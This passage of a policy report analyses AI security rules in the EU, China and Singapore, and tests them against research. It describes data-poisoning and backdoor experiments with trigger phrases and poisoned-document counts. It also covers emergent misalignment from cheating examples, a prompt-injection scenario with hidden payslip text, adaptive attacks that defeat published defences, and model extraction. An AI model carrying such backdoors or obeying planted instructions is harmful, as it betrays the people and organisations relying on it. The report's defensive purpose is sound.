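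The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it can treat similar attacks differently. Its definitions include malicious code in a model file, but the same code in an ordinary software library would probably be excluded. The draft also leaves data governance to other standards. Part of the duty to keep provenance records comes from Article 10 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to address the origin of their data. Until the draft is finished, providers can consult national guidance. For example, the *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, has a section on data security vulnerabilities and controls.

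### China's 5% limit

Chinese rules contain firmer numbers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the filing procedure for generative AI services that can influence public opinion.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a provider must check a random sample of the source's content. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must sample the data again, apply the same limit, and filter all the remaining data before training.

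These figures concern unlawful content. The standard lists 31 types of risk, and "illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to 29 of them. A companion standard on training data shows how far the idea extends. According to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the draft, its concept of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Only some of the requirements in GB/T 45654-2025 protect a system from attackers:

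| Requirement | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Sample each source before and after collection, with a 5% limit | Keeping out unlawful content |
| Filter all training data | Keeping out unlawful content |
| Discard a batch of labelled data if a sample contains unlawful content | Keeping out unlawful content |
| Ensure that at least 90% of sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks | Mostly preventing unlawful content |
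| Keep records of self-collected data | Both |
| Reject commercial data if the seller cannot vouch for their source, quality and safety | Both |
| Have different people label the data and review the labels | Both |
| Regularly audit the development framework, code and other components | Security |
| Regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any that appear | Security |

The two security requirements in the last rows cover backdoors, which ETSI's standard does not mention. But the main text sets no figure for them comparable to the 5% limit. It suggests removing a backdoor by fine-tuning or by "machine unlearning" (adjusting a model so that it loses something it has learned). A provider that uses either method still has to check whether the backdoor is gone.

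CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of training data an attacker controls. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share means more documents, which suggested that larger models were harder to poison.

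Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

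The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Using 100 documents was not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

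Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

A percentage limit such as China's therefore does little against poisoning. If all 250 poisoned documents were on one website with 10,000 pages, they would make up 2.5% of it, and the site would pass the Chinese test even if reviewers recognised every poisoned page as forbidden, though the filter should then remove those pages. Random sampling doesn't help much either. If the documents in the largest training set average 1,000 tokens, the set contains about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who reads 4,000 at random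 has a 0.4% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial product. The largest model was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

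### When clean data make poisoning worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened an attack, although some earlier studies had found that it weakened one.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers, so the poisoned data included no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned examples alone produced no German.

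Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model can associate German with either. In training, it learns to associate German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the same task without the tendency towards German, which leaves the name as the better predictor of German.

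They express the idea in a simplified formula for L, the fraction of the hidden trait that the trained model shows:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q × n<sub>c</sub>))

Here n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

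The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers placed a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean digits with correct labels, it misread 60.5%. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, with a system prompt that encouraged cheating. When the training data contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt expressed harmful aims or attitudes. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the figure rose to 15.7%.

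These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and most fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. When there were very few poisoned examples among many clean ones, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data had little effect on the attack, perhaps because their poisoned documents showed the unwanted behaviour openly.

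Even so, the finding means that companies can miss a backdoor if they check each dataset separately. Suppose the CV company fine-tunes a test model on the contractor's applications alone and sees nothing wrong. It then adds similar applications from a second contractor, and only this mixture creates the backdoor. To detect it, the company also has to test the model trained on the mixture.

Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, although they have not tested this. Their proposal affects how companies keep provenance records. China's companion standard requires source information, such as web addresses and dataset names, on every data sample, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. These labels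 could act as triggers if they became part of the training text, so it is safer to store them separately.

### How much weight rules can put on screening

Software that screens for harmful content works best when the harm is visible. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two classifiers on samples of 400 training examples. On a set of bad medical advice, Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 75.8% and a classifier based on GPT-4o flagged 95.5%. Neither flagged more than 2.25% of any dataset of false statements about seven topics. These datasets came in two versions that the classifiers rated as equally harmless, but only one version made the trained model misaligned. Llama Guard also flagged 48.8% of a set of prudent financial advice, so a company that relied on it would discard a lot of good data.

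Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. A rule that accepts a passed screen as proof that the model is safe would therefore give false assurance. Ordinary evaluations of the finished model can also miss a backdoor. Re-running them on released models, as ETSI requires, will reveal one only if the test questions happen to contain the trigger.

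The case for screening is that an attacker has to overcome several defences. Poisoned documents must enter the collection, pass the filters and keep their effect through later training, and someone must then give the trigger to a system worth attacking. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that met all these conditions.

Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, a defender can also estimate how many more the attacker must plant to get past a filter. If a filter removes 60% of the poisoned documents, only 100 of 250 remain, and 100 were not enough in the experiments. To get 250 through, the attacker has to plant 625, which gives the defender more chances to notice one. This estimate is optimistic if the documents closely resemble each other, because a filter that misses one may then miss them all.

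The defender also has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then examine the data and the trained model with methods the attacker did not foresee. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models fine-tuned on different proportions of bad medical advice. The models' internal activity showed signs of misalignment when bad advice made up only 5% of the data, while the best tests of their behaviour began to detect it at 50%. Such inspection requires access to the model's inner workings, so a company that only rents a model through an interface usually can't do it.

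Layered controls are therefore worth requiring, but the rules also have to provide for all of them failing. ETSI's standard does this in part, since its records are meant for dealing with poisoning discovered after training. Its weakness is that it leaves restoring a known good state optional. Meeting a compulsory requirement would take the CV company little more than storage space, and the company could then withdraw a poisoned dataset and return to an earlier version of its system the same day. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, however, every version of the system contains it, and the company has to start again with a different model.

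## Protecting a running system from manipulated inputs and data extraction

An AI system takes in new material every time someone uses it, even if it was built from clean data and untampered components. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to prepare loan decisions. A loan officer uploads an applicant's payslips. The agent reads them, looks up the applicant in the customer database, recommends a decision and emails the applicant if a document is missing. One payslip contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the income as verified and email ten other customers' files to an outside address.

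### Why access control does not stop the payslip

A language model receives the bank's system prompt, the officer's request and the text of the payslip as one sequence of tokens, and generates its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt than the payslip, but can't guarantee that it will.

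*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the fix for SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, does not work for prompt injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, so the NCSC says prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*).

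The agency prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person who misleads it. The applicant cannot open the bank's customer database, but the agent can, and the applicant's text reaches the agent. Access control checks identities and permissions, and every check succeeds here because the officer has logged in properly and may upload payslips, and the agent may read customer files and send emails.

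Commercial products have had this weakness. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data its user was entitled to read. The user did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Systems that take no instructions can also be manipulated through their inputs. If the bank also runs an image classifier to spot forged payslips, an applicant can alter the pixels of a scan until the classifier accepts it. The officer sees an ordinary payslip and has permission to upload it.

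### Training, filters and marked text

Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated inputs by attacking it while it learns. For each training image x with the correct label y, software searches for the small alteration δ that causes the largest error L. The model then learns from the altered image. Training therefore looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all alterations δ no larger than ε.

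The limit ε keeps the alteration small enough that a person would still give the image the same label. The method helps mainly against the kind of alteration used in training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the best models of 2024 classified over 90% of unaltered images correctly but misclassified about a quarter of images under attack.

Searching for the worst input to a language model is harder, because text changes in whole words and the number of possible texts is enormous. Developers often train on collections of known attacks instead. They also put filters around the model, usually smaller models that flag suspicious inputs or outputs. A filter has to be strict enough to catch attacks without blocking honest customers. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 documents a day, ten of them manipulated, and its filter catches 90% of the manipulated ones but also flags 1% of the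 rest. The filter then raises about 109 alarms a day, of which nine are real.

Other defences are meant to restore the separation between instructions and data. For example, the developer can mark trusted text or repeat the user's request after the untrusted document.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker study the result of each attempt, revise the input and try again. They automated this process in several ways and also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

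| Kind of defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% for one filter, above 90% for three others |
| Secret check | A hidden test gives a different result if the text contains instructions | 76% for one check, 95% once attackers knew its design |

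Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defences, and a reported 2% of the time against one of the trained models. On a selection of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Unlike a loan applicant, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence scores. But a fraudster who can open an account with the bank's software supplier can practise on the same software before approaching the bank. The tests also differed from one defence to the next, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them.

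More recent results show lower success rates, but they count every attempt, whereas Nasr and colleagues measured how often a persistent attacker eventually got through. In a public contest organised by the security company Gray Swan, with results published in March 2026, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>).

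Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, but a bank that relies on them to stop a determined fraudster is making a mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* sums up the agency's view of detection, training and marking as "doomed to failure", which is too harsh if it means these measures are useless.

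### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The bank can also assume that the agent will some day follow an instruction in a payslip, and limit its permissions so that doing so causes little harm. It could give the agent access only to the current applicant's file, only while that application is open, and let it send emails only to the address in that file. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the agent cannot open the ten other files, however the model interprets the payslip.

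Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends this kind of external constraint over instructions to the agent, and suggests issuing credentials for one action at a time. It also warns that an agent can gain more permissions as it moves between connected tools. For example, if the loan agent can start a reporting program that has access to every account, limiting the agent's own access does little to protect those accounts.

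In October 2025 Meta proposed a test called the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: to read untrusted material, to reach private data or sensitive systems, and to change things or communicate with the outside. The loan agent in its original form has all three.

Developers can also divide the work between models. In CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model receives only the officer's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the payslip but has no tools, so it can only fill in values such as the applicant's income. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every action against fixed rules. If an email address comes from the payslip and the rules allow only addresses from the bank's records, the interpreter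 blocks the email.

With this protection, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended one. The loss is moderate, but someone has to write rules for every tool. The design also does not stop one part of the attack, in which the model that reads the payslip reports a false income.

Human approval is another way to stop a deceived agent, if the person sees what the agent is about to do. If the approval screen shows a summary written by the model, a planted instruction can make the model falsify it. The screen should show the recipient and attachments, taken directly from the pending email. People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who has approved fifty harmless ones may not read the next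 one closely. Approval therefore works best when it is reserved for a few serious actions, such as sending customer data outside the bank.

### Extraction and copying

Narrow permissions do not protect information contained in the model, because an attacker can obtain some of it by asking questions. In 2023 researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT through its public interface for about $200. The model had retained these passages even though it did not normally reproduce them.

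A provider can make data extraction harder by returning less detail. A credit-scoring system that returns "refused" reveals less than one that returns "refused, 73.4821% probability of default", because the decimals show how the model reacts to tiny changes in the application. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used detailed probabilities from OpenAI's interface to reconstruct one layer of two of its older language models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces returned. But an attacker can often tell from labels alone, such as "refused", whether a person's record was in the training data, as Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021.

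Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on this kind of inference. The developer adds random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the model. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any possible result S,

P(S with the record) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(S without the record).

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's record was in a hospital's training data. If ε is 1, nothing the model reveals can raise that estimate above e/(1 + e), or about 73%. If ε is 0.1, the maximum is about 52%. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy is greatest for rare diseases, because the model has few examples of them.

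System prompts need a simpler precaution. Since users often manage to extract them, a developer should not put passwords or confidential customer details there.

Rate limits restrict how many questions an account can ask in a given time, which slows attempts to imitate a model by collecting its answers. If an imitation requires a million answers and each account can ask 1,000 questions a day, collecting them would take almost three years with one account but only a day with a thousand accounts.

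Developers report that copiers use this method. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check its account records, but the figures are plausible and show why a limit on each account is not enough. The provider also has to look for groups of accounts that share payment details, ask similar questions or become active at the same times.

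None of these measures makes copying impossible, because the useful answers a provider has to give customers are also good material for training a copy. For the bank, the main danger is that a fraudster builds an imitation of its credit-scoring model and uses it to test applications in private, where the bank's rate limit doesn't apply.

### What the European standards require

The grid of measures in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 covers model evasion and confidentiality attacks. The draft's definition of model evasion can include a whole hidden paragraph, because it isn't limited to a "small perturbation" as an adversarial example is.

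The draft's test for prompt injection is whether the attacker tries to influence the system "contrary to its intended use", so a loan officer who tells the agent to ignore an outdated address is not attacking it. A provider of an agent would need the most detail in the clause on generative AI, but that clause is short and is not divided into the grid's five tasks. Mishcon de Reya concluded in June 2026 that the available draft standards did not fully address agents.

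EN 304 223, the baseline standard from ETSI, mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but in none of its provisions. It does not mention agents. Several of its general provisions still apply to the loan agent:

| Subject | What developers or operators have to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Check and clean data and inputs when designing the model, and repeat this for certain revisions | Required |
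| Permissions | Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risks | Required |
| Unneeded functions | Manage the risks of model functions that the system does not use | Required |
| Interfaces | Protect interfaces offered to outsiders, for example with rate limits | Required |
| Human oversight | Build in the ability to oversee the system | Recommended |
| Human oversight as a risk control | Provide technical measures that make the oversight reduce the risk | Required |
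| Data extraction | Check whether outputs let users work out training data or non-public parts of the model | Recommended |
| Influence | Check whether outputs give users unintended influence over the system | Recommended |

The firm requirement on permissions is the most useful one for agents. It would require the bank to justify why an agent that handles one application at a time can read every customer's file. The rule on oversight is sensible because it prevents a company from naming a human reviewer as its safeguard without giving that person the means to notice problems. The rules are weak on data extraction, because a developer can conform without testing whether the model reveals its training data, although another provision requires developers to protect such data against unauthorised access.

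### Singapore's guidelines and other rules on agents

Singapore has official advice specifically on agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) state that AI should be secure by design and by default. The Companion Guide collects measures from industry and universities and is "not prescriptive". According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, the guidelines state that hardening only the model is not enough. This matches the experimental evidence, in which defences inside the model failed most of the time.

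On 17 June 2026 the agency released the final version of an addendum on agents, after a consultation in 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the addendum's measures are voluntary and address "system owners". The consultation draft advised owners to map an agent's workflow and choose controls that suit what the agent can do. For the loan agent, the map would show a path from the payslip through the model to the customer database and then to the email program. The bank could then break the path at whichever point costs it least.

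Australia's cyber security centre, the ACSC, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with two American agencies and the cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including reducing or dropping processes of little value. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should build in controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks. The bank could follow this advice by having a conventional program send a form letter to remind customers about missing documents, so that the agent would not need email.

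This guidance is voluntary, like NIST's proposed overlays for agents, so binding duties come mainly from older law. Britain's data protection law and China's Cybersecurity Law both cover an AI loan agent that emails ten customers' files to a fraudster. They apply less clearly if a manipulated payslip only causes the agent to accept a false income, because no data has leaked.

The voluntary texts from Singapore and the five governments are more useful than the European drafts to someone designing an agent, because they start from what the system can do. Attackers will change their wording many times before any standards body can revise a list of attacks, but the bank knows exactly which databases and mailboxes its agent can reach.

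### Attacks through a permitted user's account

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". The term most clearly covers a criminal who logs in with a loan officer's stolen password, because the criminal has no permission to use the system even though the account does.

The manipulated payslip should also qualify. The officer who uploads it is authorised and has done nothing wrong. The attacker is whoever wrote the hidden text, a third party whom neither the bank nor the provider has authorised to change the system's output.

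The applicant could reply that the bank invited the payslip, so sending it was authorised. A similar argument succeeded in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an American criminal case. The Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason.

That reasoning does not fit Article 15 well. The American statute concerned access to a computer, while Article 15 concerns attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Article 15 also lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which are usually carried out through an interface the attacker has permission to use. If permission to send an input made the sender "authorised", Article 15 would cover very few of these attacks.

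A paying customer who copies the model through its answers, or a loan officer who plants instructions to help a friend, is harder to classify as a third party. The customer has a contract with the provider and the officer works for the deployer, so a lawyer could argue that neither is one. The CEN-CENELEC draft does not resolve this. Its definition of an attack includes attempts to "make unauthorized use of an asset", which would cover both people because it depends on the use. But its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", so it again matters whether they count as third parties.

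The broader reading is better in the customer's case, because a provision that expressly covers confidentiality attacks would miss most model copying if it excluded customers. The officer's case is less certain. A provider cannot vet the bank's employees, but it can limit each officer to their own applications and log what they upload. These limits also reduce the damage from a stolen password or an innocent upload, so a provider has little to gain by arguing that the law does not require them.

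### Whether anyone can comply

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against manipulation, but attackers who adapt can defeat nearly every published defence, and Britain's cybersecurity agency doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. Critics of the duty can therefore argue that no provider can honestly declare that a high-risk system built on a language model complies. On this argument, the duty either effectively bans such systems or encourages providers to sign declarations they know to be false.

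The usual reply is that the law does not require systems to be immune to attack. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's draft states that eliminating every risk is impossible and gives no guarantee against all attacks. ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after the controls are applied. The duty also applies to the whole system, so a provider can use a model that attackers sometimes deceive, as long as the rest of the system contains the damage.

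Suppose, for illustration, that the loan agent receives 100 manipulated payslips in a year and the model follows five of them. With the original permissions, each successful attack exposes ten customers' files, or 50 in total. If the agent can open only the current applicant's file, the same five attacks expose no other customer's data, which removes the most serious consequence even though the model is just as easy to manipulate.

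This reply is convincing for agents whose dangerous actions are separate from their main task, but less so for a general assistant that has to read a person's mail, search their files and write to strangers. The Record reports that the NCSC's author discussed a proposed safeguard whose inventor admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". High-risk systems usually have a narrower purpose, such as assessing loans, so providers can restrict them without making them useless.

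The reply is weakest where the system's answer itself causes the harm. In the example, the five applicants still have their false incomes accepted. The bank can correct this by confirming incomes with employers or the tax authority, so that the decision no longer depends on a document the applicant controls. The provider of a CV-screening system has no independent source for most of what applicants write. It can score each CV separately, so that a hidden instruction cannot lower other applicants' scores, and have a person read the highest-ranked CVs in full. If too many manipulated CVs still reach the shortlist, changing the system's permissions will not help, and the provider will have to stop using a language model for the ranking.

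## Organisational measures: responsibility, staff, suppliers and maintenance

Removing a language model from a product costs money and disappoints customers, so a provider needs someone with the authority to order the removal. Providers use organisational measures to decide in advance who has that authority, who needs training, what suppliers have to report and who installs an urgent update.

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital buys a system that searches chest scans for tumours and drafts a report for the radiologist. A device manufacturer sells the system under its own name but built it on another company's general-purpose model. Under the EU AI Act, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The model developer is a supplier, with separate duties for its model. The Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices begin in August 2028, so they apply to this system. According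 to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an update by the law firm Taylor Wessing, industry associations asked for a single route through medical device law, but the legislators did not adopt it.

### The person in charge

The manufacturer must have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires this system to include "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The framework need not name a single head of security, so the manufacturer can divide the work between its software, legal and medical departments, as long as it records who does what.

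The hospital has a narrower duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign human oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These will usually be radiologists, who can overrule a finding but do not run the hospital's network.

Some older cybersecurity rules are more specific. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to name a person responsible for network security and adopt internal security rules. New York's Department of Financial Services requires most of the banks and insurers it regulates to appoint a chief information security officer, who must report to the board at least once a year. That officer and the highest-ranking executive must sign an annual compliance statement. The regulation does not mention AI, but in October 2024 the department published a letter explaining how the regulation applies to AI-related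 risks.

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, divides tasks among developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control data permissions and integrity. The hospital is both a system operator and the custodian of its patients' scans. But no provision requires an organisation to name a person in charge of AI security.

### Training

ETSI requires organisations to include AI security in their training and tailor it to people's jobs. Developers must learn secure coding and design for AI. Organisations must also require "all staff" to stay aware of the latest AI-related threats, which, read literally, includes staff whose work does not involve AI.

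The AI Act's training duty already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but legislators weakened it in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. A course that covers biased results but not manipulated scans could satisfy this duty.

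New York's letter is more specific about security. It advises that companies deploying AI should train the relevant staff to defend AI systems from attack, and should teach other users how to avoid disclosing confidential information in their queries.

A hospital study suggests that general security training achieves little. In a 2025 paper, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Training given immediately after a mistake lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points. The experiment did not cover attacks on AI, but it is a reason to focus training on people with a specific task, such as radiologists who could learn to spot stray text on a scan.

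### Separation of duties and management systems

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make and approve a sensitive change. If one engineer retrains the tumour model and another approves its release, the second can catch honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a signatory must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee could oversee the risks, a head of research manage them, a risk officer monitor that work, and internal auditors check all of it. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, a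 risk officer might be unable to test the model and would have to rely on the research team's account of it.

A security management system makes such arrangements part of a cycle in which the organisation identifies its risks, assigns measures to people, checks the results and corrects what failed. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known standard for such systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI more generally.

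The draft standard prEN 18282 only recommends these systems, although CEN-CENELEC included "organizational and technical solutions" in its scope. The draft's informative annex on organisational controls has three headings: an AI management system, good software engineering practice, and the inclusion of AI in the organisation's security management system.

Other rules fill much of this gap. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to set out how they will meet any requirements that harmonised standards do not cover. The published standard on quality management, EN 18286, helps with the procedures. The NIS 2 Directive applies to most larger hospitals and many device manufacturers. It requires their management to approve security measures and take training, and it also covers supplier security. Article 32 of the GDPR binds both the hospital and any company that processes patient data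 on its behalf.

However, none of these binding rules specifically requires the manufacturer's engineers to learn about data poisoning or prompt injection. EN 304 223 nearly does, but it is voluntary. CEN-CENELEC could fix this by moving a short training requirement from the annex into the main text.

### Contracts with suppliers

The manufacturer cannot document a model it knows little about. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models under a free, open-source licence.

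This is difficult if the manufacturer rents the model through a cloud company and has no contract with its developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two solutions. In one, the manufacturer makes an agreement with every supplier, including those it has never dealt with. In the other, information passes along the existing contracts, from developer to cloud company to manufacturer. Schnurr recommends the second because a provider may not know who all its suppliers' suppliers are.

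The drawback is delay. If the model developer, the cloud company and the manufacturer each take five working days to review a warning and pass it on, the hospital learns of the flaw after three weeks. Contracts in such a chain therefore need deadlines for passing on security warnings.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. This protects a company whose search engine an AI agent consults. But it lets a model developer avoid the duty by supplying its model through a cloud company, unless the contracts pass the duty on. The research centre that published the paper received support from companies including Microsoft, which sells access to models, although the views are Schnurr's own.

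ETSI requires developers and operators to investigate external providers before working with them, but only recommends making sure the providers follow the standard. The hospital therefore has to negotiate the details itself. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

### What the hospital must learn and do

The manufacturer's instructions for use connect its duties to the hospital's. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to state the level of cybersecurity the manufacturer tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover the system's expected lifetime, maintenance and updates, and any changes the manufacturer planned in advance.

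The hospital must follow these instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Much of its duty therefore depends on what the manufacturer writes in the instructions. If they require the hospital to install security updates within a week, ignoring them breaches the Act, but an authority will find a breach harder to prove if they only recommend "regular updates".

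Other rules divide the work differently:

| Rule | Supplier's side | User's side |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Quality management, instructions for use and corrections | Following instructions, human oversight, monitoring and logs |
| EN 304 223 | Security testing, documentation and patches | Checks on suppliers, delivery of patches and guidance for staff |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Security of personal data processed for a customer | Security of the organisation's own processing |
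| China, Cybersecurity Law | Repair of flaws in network products, warnings to users and maintenance for the agreed period | A responsible person, internal rules and at least six months of network logs |
| New York, financial cybersecurity regulation | Mainly what the customer's contract requires | A security officer, staff training and checks on suppliers |

### A flaw in the model

In March 2029, researchers discover that tiny text in the corner of a scan can make the model report healthy lungs. This weakness is realistic, because in 2025 Jan Clusmann and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in medical images could make commercial models overlook lesions.

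The model developer should warn the manufacturer first, but the AI Act does not clearly require it to do so promptly. Developers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on those models, but the manufacturer might not read a revised document for months. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies in a supply chain exchange information and notify each other of modifications. The written agreement therefore has to cover prompt warnings.

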